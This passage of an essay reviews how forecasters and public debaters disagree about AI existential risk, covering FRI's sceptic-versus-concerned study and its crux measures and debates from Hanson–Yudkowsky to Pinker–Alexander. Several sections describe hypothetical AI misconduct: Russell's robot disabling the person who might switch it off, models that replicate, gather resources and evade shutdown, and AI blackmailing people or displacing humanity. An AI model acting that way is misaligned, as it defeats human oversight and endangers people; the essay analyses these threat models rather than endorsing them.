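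*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that AI experts and superforecasters did not persuade each other much. The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a broader category of AI catastrophe, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. The experts were also more pessimistic about nuclear weapons and biological risks, but the gap was much wider for AI.

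The two groups often agreed about the near future. Superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. (AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.) That five-year gap does little to explain why the groups' estimates of extinction risk differed eightfold.

Some readers suspected that the participants had never had a proper argument. Scott Alexander thought many of them had barely encountered the case that AI could cause human extinction, and that they could not absorb it in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that he was unprepared to defend his own view because, after so much time on LessWrong, he had mostly forgotten that smart people disagreed with it. Damien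 Laird recalled that comments and messages dwindled as the tournament went on. FRI designed its second experiment partly to test these criticisms.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

The second experiment, an adversarial collaboration about AI alone, ran from 1 April to 31 May 2023. FRI published the full report in 2024, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed version in 2025.

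FRI chose eleven sceptics who had put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had argued well for their forecasts. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The eleven members of the "concerned" group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and FRI expected all of them to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the effective altruist funder that paid for the study, recommended the first candidates.

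FRI paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week over eight weeks. Most of the discussion took place on a private online forum, where moderators opened threads on the main points of dispute and stepped in the few times an exchange turned combative. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls. The sceptics also had background reading, including the essay series *Most Important Century* by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Most of them attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk.

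The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. This narrow definition excludes a scenario in which an AI took permanent control of the world but kept a billion people alive and working.

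### How far the forecasts moved

At the start, the median concerned participant put the risk at 25% and the median sceptic at 0.10%. Eight weeks later the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Six concerned participants had lowered their forecasts and none had raised them. Five sceptics had raised their forecasts and four had lowered them, not counting a sixth increase that only corrected a typing error.

Participants mostly gave reasons other than the dialogue for the fall from 25% to 20%. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to react. Three of the six concerned participants who became less worried cited policy responses. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because it now seemed more likely that governments and companies would coordinate to slow research. Another went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about the regulation that Europe and the United States might adopt.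 The third went from 25% to 20% because the relevant people were taking the risk more seriously than expected.

That third person's forecast was the median of the concerned group, so the median would have stayed at 25% if that person had not changed it. The six lowered their forecasts by a total of 55 percentage points, and the three who cited policy account for 38 of those points.

Only one of the other three clearly credited the project for the change. This participant went from 65% to 55% because the discussions and forecasting exercises had made an AI takeover without immediate extinction seem more likely. The participant now gave such a takeover about a 10% chance, so the drop hardly brought them closer to the sceptics. Another had found *Homo sapiens*' record of wiping out other human species less bleak than expected, and the last gave no reason.

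Argument had a clearer effect on some of the sceptics, though the changes were tiny. One raised their forecast from 0.4% to 1.1% after considering how risky a transition from human to AI supremacy might be, and that an AI might not care about people at all. Another went from 0.1% to 0.2% after realising that a collapse before 2100 would count even if the last people died later, and learning how worried some AI developers were, including Geoffrey Hinton. A third became more worried after discussing instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems would seek resources whatever their goals. They then decided that regulation might cause AI to stagnate, and finished at 2%, down from 3%.

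FRI had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the discussions from the effect of the news. But the two groups' forecasts remained far apart even after two months of paid, moderated debate.

### Did they understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues first tested the tournament critics' explanation that people kept disagreeing because they had not engaged with the opposing case or did not understand it. Lack of time could no longer easily explain the disagreement, since the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. When the project ended, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, then compared each group's arguments for its own side with the other group's version of them.

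The two versions mostly matched. Both groups reported the sceptical arguments that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk is theoretical. Both also reported the concerned arguments that AI is progressing fast, that alignment is a hard technical problem, and that competition may make developers careless.

Each side's account of the other's arguments had gaps. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' version omitted the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that human survival would require many things to go right. The omission is serious because that argument directly answers the sceptics' own leading argument. The concerned group's version had no separate entry for the sceptics' argument that 2100 is too soon for AI to be that dangerous.

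FRI's researchers judged the match themselves rather than having participants grade their opponents' summaries, which would have been a stricter test. They also didn't directly ask whether people felt understood, though some participants volunteered that the other side was misunderstanding them. Seven of the eleven sceptics were satisfied with the concerned group and one was dissatisfied, while six of the eleven concerned participants were satisfied with the sceptics and three were dissatisfied. The evidence against the misunderstanding explanation seems "moderate", as Rosenberg and colleagues call it in one place, rather than "strong", as they call it in another.

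The experiment was also lopsided. The sceptics put in more than twice as many hours as the concerned group, and they had a reading list and expert speakers from the other side. The concerned group got no equivalent introduction to the sceptics' arguments. The study is therefore a much better test of whether doomers' arguments can persuade well-informed sceptics than of the reverse.

One commenter concluded from this that if an argument cannot bring intelligent people with good forecasting records anywhere near your view, it is probably not good enough to overcome the usual unreliability of long arguments about the future. That is a reasonable worry for doomers. But superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on geopolitical questions that closed within two years, and Rosenberg and colleagues know of no evidence that anybody can forecast technology well over many decades.

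### How to measure a crux

A second possible explanation is that the two groups expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, their views should move much closer together once they know what happened. To test this, participants and staff collected about 250 ideas for cruxes, nearly all of them events that might happen by 2030. FRI turned the most promising into 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each, and 4 that took about an hour. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. FRI then calculated how likely they must think a catastrophe would be if the event did not happen.

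An event can be alarming without being a good crux. If somebody would be terrified by a certain piece of news but thinks there is only one chance in a thousand of hearing it, she will probably learn almost nothing by waiting for it. FRI therefore measured the *value of information* (VOI), which is how much a person can expect to learn from the answer. Let *u* be her current probability of catastrophe and *c* her probability that the crux event happens. Her probability of catastrophe becomes *u*₁ if the event happens and *u*₀ if it doesn't. Then

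VOI = *c* × K(*u*₁, *u*) + (1 − *c*) × K(*u*₀, *u*),

where K measures how far one probability is from another:

K(*p*, *r*) = *p* log(*p*/*r*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*)).

K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with logarithms to base 10. One way to score a forecaster is to take the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. If *p* is the right probability, K(*p*, *r*) is how much she should expect that score to improve when she replaces *r* with *p*.

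FRI chose a logarithmic measure because it thinks a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. The measure still gives the second change nearly nine times the weight of the first, but a comparison in percentage points would give it thirty times the weight.

Rosenberg and colleagues describe a concerned participant whose P(doom) is 25%. She finds a crux with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her P(doom) falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it rises to 29.7%. These numbers are consistent, since 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. The distance K is 0.0536 for the first outcome and 0.0025 for the second, so

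VOI = 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.0127.

For comparison, the best possible question is whether AI will in fact cause an existential catastrophe. For someone who puts the probability at 25%, the answer to that question has a value of 0.244, so her crux is about 5% as valuable. More than four fifths of the crux's value comes from its less likely outcome, because that outcome would change her mind much more.

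A sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% might find a crux that also has a 20% chance of happening, and that would move her to 3.37% if it happened and 0.41% if it didn't. The crux has a value of only 0.0023. But because she is already nearly certain that there will be no catastrophe, even the oracle would have a value of just 0.024 to her, and the crux provides about 9.5% of that. FRI built these two examples to match its results for each participant's own best question. The median share was 5.29% in the concerned group and 9.53% among the sceptics.

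A question has zero value of information (VOI) for a forecaster whose P(doom) would be the same whatever the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, a public package of the study's data and code, gives the example of a participant with the alias Eve. She gave a 15% chance of a yes to a question about serious cyberattacks, but her P(doom) would be 3% either way.

### When an answer brings people closer

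Two people can both learn something from an answer and still be just as far apart afterwards. FRI's other measure, the *value of discrimination* (VOD), shows whether they should expect to end up closer. It begins with the distance between their two probabilities of catastrophe, *a* and *b*, measured in both directions:

D(*a*, *b*) = K(*a*, *b*) + K(*b*, *a*).

This works out as the gap between the probabilities multiplied by the gap between the logarithms of their odds. The value of discrimination is the distance now minus the distance they should expect once they know the answer:

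VOD = D(*a*, *b*) − [*q* × D(*a*₁, *b*₁) + (1 − *q*) × D(*a*₀, *b*₀)].

The small numbers again mean "if it happens" and "if it doesn't". The two people usually disagree about how likely the event is, so FRI calculates *q* as a compromise by multiplying their odds together, taking the square root, and converting the result back into a probability. A question with a positive VOD is a convergent crux, and one with a negative VOD is a divergent crux, which is expected to push the two people further apart.

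The best convergent crux was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models could plan how to replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests whether AI systems have dangerous abilities. FRI works through the answers of the pair for whom this question had the median effect, whom it calls Blake and Yael.

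| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(doom) now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| P(doom) if testers find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| P(doom) if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance that they find them | 15% | 31.5% | |

The compromise probability *q* is 22.17%. By FRI's measure, Blake and Yael are now 0.493 apart. They would be 0.696 apart if testers found the abilities and 0.401 apart if they didn't. Weighted by *q*, these average about 0.466, a reduction of 5.35%. FRI reduces their 22.7-point gap by the same percentage, to 21.48 points.

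This last step mixes two scales, because the 5.35% is a share of the logarithmic distance, not the gap in points. Weighting the gaps in points directly gives an expected gap of 0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points. The best crux that 22 people found in eight weeks would therefore narrow a gap of nearly 23 points by about one point.

Even that point depends on whose probabilities one uses. If Yael's own 31.5% is right, the expected gap is 0.315 × 30.3 + 0.685 × 19.2 = 22.7, the same as today. This is because a consistent forecaster can't expect new evidence to move her in a particular direction, and Blake would hardly move at all. The expected gap shrinks only if one gives some weight to Blake's belief that testers probably won't find the abilities. If they do find them, Blake and Yael will be further apart than they are now. The test that Mira and Tom agreed on in the earlier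 example was a better crux because it would bring them closer whatever the result.

The same effect is larger for another pair, Flint and Riley. The METR question removes 23% of their disagreement, mainly because Flint puts the chance that testers will find the abilities at 1% and Riley puts it at 55%. FRI's measure gives higher scores to questions on which one side is likely to be badly surprised. Looking for such questions is sensible, but it is different from looking for evidence that both sides would interpret in the same way.

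### What the cruxes revealed

FRI compared all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, and one of the METR question's two versions was still the strongest convergent crux for 49 of them. The median sceptic would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1% if testers found the abilities, but gave this only a 1% chance. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance, and would lower their risk estimate to 22.78% if 2030 passed without such a finding. Most of the expected convergence therefore comes from concerned participants becoming slightly less worried if testers don't find the abilities by then.

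Some concerned participants thought a positive finding would be reassuring, because it would show that the tests worked or would prompt governments to respond. Others thought it would mean dangerous AI was closer. A sceptic with the alias James pointed out that the models might only barely have the abilities, and that nothing in the question required them to harm anyone. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on LessWrong said that the most advanced models need specialised hardware, so on one reading a condition in the question would be much harder to meet than the rest and would take a team of human engineers. Two people could look at the same test results in 2030 and disagree about whether the event had happened.

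Several popular topics were not cruxes. The median participant in each group would not change their P(doom) on learning whether American economic growth had averaged 4% a year, or whether the US government had started to require companies to safety-test AI systems before release. The questions that mattered differed between the groups. An accepted solution to the alignment problem would lower the median concerned participant's P(doom) to 2% but would not change the median sceptic's. The sceptics cared more about whether a technology capable of killing everyone was coming, and whether an AI had swung an election by itself. Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds.

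The median concerned participant would put the risk at 9% if governments enforced an international halt to AI research for at least six months, and at about 22% if they didn't. For the median sceptic, the figures were 0.09% and 0.10%. Participants were mostly considering what sort of world would agree to a pause, so these figures don't estimate what a pause would achieve. But the sceptics plainly saw little to gain from one.

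One of the strongest divergent cruxes was also about policy, namely whether the US government would be carrying out at least four of twelve ideas that Luke Muehlhauser had published at Open Philanthropy. Every concerned participant would be less worried if it were, and their median forecast was 65%. The median sceptic put the chance at 15% and would not change their P(doom) either way. If a compromise between these forecasts is right, the government probably won't be carrying out that many, and the concerned group will become more worried while the sceptics' estimates stay the same.

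Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that what happens by 2030 explains only a small part of the disagreement. They had hoped to find better cruxes, but they give some reasons why even good ones might score low. One is that the years to 2030 are a small part of the time to 2100. Another is that, mathematically, a sceptic whose forecast is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of it ever rising above 1%.

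The conclusion is better supported for single events than for the whole period, because FRI never asked how people would react to several surprises together. A sceptic who barely changed their forecast after one dangerous incident might change it a lot after five, and a doomer might also change theirs a lot after seven quiet years.

The individual forecasts are also shaky. FRI asked twice about two AI disasters in a row, the second deadlier or costlier than the first. Concerned participants' median P(doom) after such disasters was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent an hour, so the same event went from raising their P(doom) to lowering it. FRI also resampled its participants to see which rankings might be due to chance. A few of the top questions kept their ranks, but much of the order below them was mostly noise, especially among the sceptics. People also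 don't always react as they predict. Concerned participants often said that particular policies would change their forecasts very little, yet three of them had just become less worried because of policy news.

### The next thousand years

The third explanation was that the groups disagreed about the long run. At a participant's suggestion, FRI asked everyone about events well beyond 2100 and about outcomes less extreme than extinction. The two groups' answers were much closer than one would expect from the headline forecasts.

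Both groups expected powerful AI by 2100. The median sceptic put the chance at 90%, and the median concerned participant at 88%. FRI defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. It then asked about a group of bad outcomes that included extinction through AI, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average human well-being below 4 on a scale of 10.

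| When a bad outcome from AI happens | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

(Medians of separate questions need not add up, which is why the sceptics' three periods come to more than 30%.)

The sceptics were not especially optimistic about AI, but they thought that disaster, if it came, would probably take centuries. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world was 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450, and three of the eleven sceptics answered "never".

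FRI asked some of the sceptics why they expected powerful AI by 2100 but thought it would take another 350 years to take charge. They thought a long tail of important tasks would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. They expected robots to improve more slowly than software, and thought AI might run out of useful training data. They also gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI and then not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group. Doomers would reply that a sufficiently intelligent system would solve robotics itself, and could meanwhile pay or blackmail people to act for it.

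The agreement at 1,000 years is real but limited, because the bad outcomes range from misery to extinction, and two people can give the same total while fearing different things. On whether an AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, the medians were 12% and 0.02%. They were 32% and 1% on whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, so the dispute is about more than whether a few people would survive. Rosenberg and colleagues came to think that part of the remaining disagreement reflected broader differences over what counts as good evidence and had little to do with AI.

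The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that world output would jump by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2%. Ten of the 22 participants thought such a boom would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw a boom as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, and others saw it as a warning that powerful AI had arrived. Andreessen expects AI to make everyone much richer, so an accelerationist could have added something to this discussion.

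### Who was missing, and whether 1% is low

FRI picked people from the two ends of the range and left out anyone in between, so the study can't show how wide the disagreement is among people who think about AI. Even the two ends weren't very extreme. The most worried participant began at 65%, well short of Yudkowsky's 95%, and several sceptics objected to the idea that they were unconcerned. One said that a 1% risk was a high risk. Another wrote that there should be "no difference in the policy response" whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%, because both were far too high.

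If many sceptics think this way, the argument over P(doom) matters less than it seems. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 25% can both support independent safety tests, or a law that makes companies report dangerous incidents, because these measures impose little burden compared with even a small chance of billions of deaths.

The remark is less convincing when the policy has serious downsides. By the earlier calculation for a year's delay, someone who puts the risk at 1% should accept the wait only if safety work would remove nearly three quarters of that risk, while for someone at 25%, removing a thirtieth would be more than enough. The two should therefore disagree about a pause unless they also give weight to future generations or think that delay does very little harm.

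An accelerationist who puts the risk at 1% would probably see significant downsides to delay, and might also welcome the displacement that the concerned group expected in 2045. FRI didn't treat displacement as bad in itself in its questionnaire, and some participants said they didn't necessarily think it was bad.

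## Public debates, open letters and their audiences

FRI paid the participants in its experiments to argue in private. Most of the famous arguments about AI doom happened in public, where each speaker was also trying to win over listeners. A public exchange can therefore change the minds of the debaters, the audience or both. Until about 2023, the doomers' opponents were nearly always sceptics or less pessimistic safety researchers, and accelerationists joined later.

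### Three arguments among insiders

In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared, about whether one AI project could suddenly far surpass the rest of the world. Yudkowsky pointed out that fairly small changes to the ape brain had made humans far more powerful than chimpanzees. He argued that an AI that could redesign itself would also get better at making further improvements, so a small team's program might become overwhelmingly powerful very quickly. Hanson answered that farming and industry had both sped up growth enormously, but no single farm or factory took over the world, because innovations came in many small pieces that others could copy or buy. Yudkowsky replied that human brains had kept roughly the same design throughout that history, so it contained no example of what happens when the brain itself improves.

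Hanson then asked how many deep insights such a project would need. Twenty insights that each doubled its ability would multiply it about a million times (2²⁰), and he doubted that even this would be enough. He also saw little sign that AI researchers made such discoveries in quick succession. They got no further because Yudkowsky thought ability came mainly from a few general principles, while Hanson thought it came from a great deal of specific knowledge. Today's language models give each view some support. One general design works for law, chemistry and programming, which favours Yudkowsky, but the models needed vast amounts of data and several rival companies build them, which favours Hanson.

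In 2019, Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that people need not fear a machine takeover, because evolution gave humans a drive to dominate and nothing similar has shaped AI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell objected in a Facebook discussion. He described a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee, and a person who might switch it off. If the robot can disable that person, doing so makes it more likely to get the coffee.

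Suppose the robot gets 1 point for fetching the coffee, and there is a 1% chance that the person switches it off first. The robot would average 0.99 points if it left the person alone and 1 point if it disabled them. LeCun answered that only a very foolish engineer would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards, and that people could add more whenever it misbehaved. His fix works in this example because any penalty above 0.01 points for harming the person makes the robot leave them alone.

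Russell had shown that a harmless goal can produce harmful behaviour, and LeCun had shown that a designer who foresees the behaviour can prevent it. They still disagreed about whether designers could foresee enough of the harmful shortcuts that a very capable system would find, or correct the system after it had found one, and a toy example could not settle that. In his book *Human Compatible*, Russell proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want and so have a reason to let people stop them. In 2023 LeCun was still arguing on stage that engineers could build safe objectives into AI.

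The participants in the third exchange were all worried about AI. In late 2021, MIRI published long written conversations between Yudkowsky and other researchers, including Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano. Ngo pressed Yudkowsky for predictions that his theory of intelligence had made in advance. Christiano expected AI to transform the world through fast but fairly continuous progress, while Yudkowsky expected sharper jumps. The two looked for a near-term event on which their forecasts differed, and found one in whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%.

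AI systems reached it in July 2025. Yudkowsky had thought this at least twice as likely as the other forecaster had, so someone who had trusted both equally should now favour him by about two to one. That is a modest gain given how surprising the event was, and it concerns the speed of progress, not whether AI will kill anyone. But it is one of the few results of a public exchange that a third party can check.

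### When the opponent wants AI faster

Early in 2024, Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, debated Guillaume Verdon, the e/acc founder known as Beff Jezos, for about three hours on the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk*. Unlike most earlier exchanges, this one put a doomer opposite a self-declared accelerationist. Leahy used thought experiments about technologies too destructive for everyone to own, and tried to find out where Verdon would allow a limit. Verdon repeatedly warned of the danger of giving any central authority the power to set one. Each described a catastrophe that the other's policy might cause, and neither persuaded the other.

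Liron Shapira has since turned such meetings into a regular show. In the second half of 2026, he debated Prakash Narayanan, a former investment banker who posts about AI on X as @8teAPi. Narayanan once had "e/acc" in his profile but removed it because he disliked the movement's emphasis on replacing humanity and the far-right ideas around it. He is still an accelerationist in the ordinary sense, because he believes AI should arrive faster. He expects that within a year AI systems will do the research that makes their successors more capable, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

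When Shapira asked for his P(doom), Narayanan first said it was probably 0%, and maybe 5% at the high end. Shapira's summary of the debate gives Narayanan's forecast for 2050 as "literally zero". But Narayanan also gave a 5% chance that people will have replaced every human body with a silicon substrate by 2050, and he said all biological creatures might die.

These answers are consistent only if a person who continues in silicon still counts as a living human, so that the end of every human body need not be doom. If survival requires living human bodies, Narayanan's P(doom) is at least 5%. Many people would also want to know whether everyone had chosen the change, and whether the machines were the same people or only good imitations.

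The definition explains only a small part of the gap, though. Shapira says AI will *likely* doom humanity, which means more than 50%. If Narayanan adopted the stricter definition and moved to 5%, they would still be more than 45 points apart. Most of the remaining dispute is about power and speed. Narayanan calls AI a multiplayer game, in which somebody has to pay for every data centre and no single system can take control of the future. He compares the doomers' scenario to a perpetual motion machine because he thinks it produces enormous physical change without the necessary money and time. Shapira answers that self-replicating machines could multiply like bacteria, without waiting for construction crews.

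Another problem with Narayanan's zero is that someone who gives an event a probability of exactly zero can't consistently raise it, whatever the evidence, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Shapira asked whether something far more shocking than the attack on Hugging Face could convince him that doom was real. Narayanan said he already expected much crazier things to happen. If he expects alarming events and thinks none of them makes extinction more likely, such events will not bring him and Shapira into agreement. His first answer, which went as high as 5%, leaves more room for evidence to change his estimate.

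Unclear wording also caused trouble on 6 June 2026, when Shapira (2026) debated a series of challengers at LessOnline, a rationalist conference in Berkeley. His first claim was that "godlike" AI is coming soon. One challenger argued that it might need more electricity than the Earth could supply, and doubted that it would arrive before 2032. Shapira said that 2032 was soon. By then half the audience had raised their flags, so under the rules the next challenger took over. Shapira told a later challenger that "soon" meant within ten years, but added that he would call even 2050 pretty soon. The challenger doubted the ten-year forecast and was uncertain about twenty years. If the debate had begun with a written definition and a date, this disagreement could have been clear from the start.

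Debaters sometimes come to understand each other without agreeing. In April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, Shapira invited the short seller Steven Balik to discuss whether Yudkowsky had called for violence. According to the contents list of Shapira's *Are AI Doomers “Calling for Violence” Against AI CEOs*, Shapira passed an "ideological Turing test", meaning that he stated Balik's position as Balik would, and the two found common ground. But Balik kept calling Yudkowsky an "esoterrorist". The list is Shapira's own, so it is weaker evidence than an assessment from Balik would be.

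### A refused duel

The best-known exchange of late 2026 began on 20 September, when Scott Alexander used X to challenge the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to publicly defend his dismissal of AI doom in a debate. The episode notes to Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift* give the stakes as $5,000 against $1,000. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027* and has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker is sceptical of AI doom but is not an accelerationist.

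Pinker and Alexander had been on opposite sides for years. In *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, Freitas-Groff (2018) argued that their two camps shouldn't be so far apart. In 2022 both men took part in email discussions that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in a blog post, *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*. By his account, Pinker was more impressed by the blunders of the language model GPT-3, and Alexander by its abilities. The next year Pinker wrote that discussions of AI's existential threat had lost contact with every field of knowledge "outside the theater of the imagination", in a passage that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023).

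In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined the debate six days after the challenge. He called formal debates with an audience vote "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He wrote that they force a complicated issue into two positions and reward witty put-downs and displays of dominance, and that the result depends on who bought tickets. His side won the only one he had taken part in, which opened with Malcolm Gladwell calling his hair effeminate. Pinker suggested that if Alexander wanted a bet, it should be on a verifiable prediction.

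Alexander agreed that debating in person is bad for finding the truth, but said he hadn't proposed it for that purpose. He thought Pinker's public writing on AI was dishonourable, and he wanted to read it back to him on stage and ask "Really? Really?" after each sentence. Pinker maintained that he had criticised ideas and never insulted Alexander. He may not have insulted Alexander, but the passage from 2023 accuses the people worried about AI of a "bad epistemic habit", so it isn't surprising that some of them took it personally.

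In his letter, Pinker argued that doomers treat intelligence as a single quantity, which they extend from animals to people and then to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and its knowledge of the world is limited by what it can observe and test.

Alexander replied by pointing to an earlier disagreement with Pinker. In 2022, critics had noticed that GPT-3 could not work out how many trophies are on a table when someone adds one to two. Alexander predicted that larger models would get past such failures, Pinker doubted it, and GPT-4 solved the problem easily. Alexander reasoned that if each generation is smarter than the last, some later one will be smarter than people, and that this argument requires no grand theory of intelligence. He also cited research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single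 factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI systems' benchmark scores.

Pinker had addressed the appeal to a single factor years before, in a passage that Richard Hanania published with their emails in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*. Pinker wrote that a car with a better engine often has a better sound system too, so a magazine can give each car one overall score. But he argued that the score doesn't explain how engines work or give any reason to expect a "supervehicle". Alexander answers in his letter that size also has many dimensions. A snake can be longer than a person but much less tall, yet nobody doubts that a cruise ship is bigger than a human being.

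Alexander has the stronger case on this part of the argument. It makes sense to call one system smarter than another at nearly everything, and his forecasts about language models were more accurate than Pinker's. But the other half of Pinker's objection is about how far a brilliant system could get without slow experiments, and neither the trend nor the single factor shows that. Narayanan made a similar point when he asked who would pay for the data centres.

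Pinker also thinks doomers confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate, which reopens the dispute over Russell's coffee robot. Readers of the Alignment Forum's copy of the 2022 exchange had already complained that he seemed not to know the instrumental convergence argument, which doesn't depend on such a wish. The 2019 dispute therefore came up again in 2022 and 2026, with mostly new participants who weren't bound by earlier participants' concessions.

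Pinker admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected AI companies to release products so recklessly, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家*, a Chinese news report on his letter. He also takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI agents seriously, and wants independent oversight and legal accountability. But he wrote this before Alexander had sent his arguments, so his concessions owe more to events than to the correspondence.

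Two months later, Pinker (2026) replied in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a 52-minute read. It opens with the passage of *AI 2027* in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and repeats that competitive debates are a poor way to seek the truth. Robbins (2026), in the satire *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, observed that the two men agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. In her telling, however, Alexander would want a permanent ban on minds smarter than humans if alignment research failed.

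### What happened to the audiences

Hanson and Yudkowsky met again in June 2011, this time in front of an audience at the trading firm Jane Street. They debated whether the first to develop self-improving AI would quickly control a much larger share of the world than the pioneers of farming or industry had. According to Hanson's blog, the vote was 45 to 40 in Yudkowsky's favour beforehand and 33 to 32 in Hanson's favour afterwards. Hanson claimed the win but said it probably meant little, since contrarians usually win such votes. Both men received fewer votes the second time, 20 fewer in total, and the counts don't show whether the missing voters had become undecided or left.

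The Munk Debate, held in Toronto in June 2023, had a larger audience. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark defended the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell opposed it. Support for the motion fell from 67% to 64%, so the sceptics won under the usual rule of judging a debate by which side gains more support.

That rule favours whichever side starts behind. If both cases were equally persuasive and one in ten people on each side changed their minds, a majority of 67% would lose 6.7 points and gain 3.3, ending at 63.6%. This is almost exactly what happened in Toronto, so the vote is no evidence that the sceptics argued better. It does suggest that two hours of debate between four prominent speakers barely changed the overall balance of opinion.

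The most detailed evidence about an audience comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), which reports attendees' opinions before and after a book event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then took questions from the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and from the audience for another 13.

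About 180 people attended, of whom 129 answered an anonymous survey beforehand and 113 answered it afterwards. Kestin and Soares could match the two sets of answers for 89 people. For the main question, respondents chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%, for the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies proceed "largely unimpeded". They also said how confident they were in that answer and whether they agreed with the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that Hinton and Bengio had signed. The second survey added a question about how much they had known about the subject before that day.

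The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean, which Kestin and Soares calculated from the middle of each range, rose only 6.4 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, although the two median ranges are 20 points apart. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 stayed in the same range.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change in points |
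|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One other person had heard nothing at all about the subject.)

The least knowledgeable people changed their views the most. The simplest explanation is that the others had already heard and considered the arguments. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, such as the idea that systems trained on human writing might understand human values better. But the experts' decline comes from two people, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the evidence for it is weak.

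Confidence also rose, especially among people with little prior knowledge, who gained 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take the link between higher estimates and higher confidence as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs, but it could equally mean that a fluent speaker had made a hard question seem easier. Agreement that AI risk should be a global priority had little room to rise, going from 93% to 96%, but the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

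Kestin and Soares call the conversation two-sided, and Kestin did raise objections he had collected from colleagues and the AI safety community. But no sceptic or accelerationist was on stage to develop an opposing case or press Soares on his answers. Both men also wrote up the results, and one of them had been trying to persuade the audience. The event was therefore a sympathetic book talk with questions, and its effect is closer to that of one good speech than a debate.

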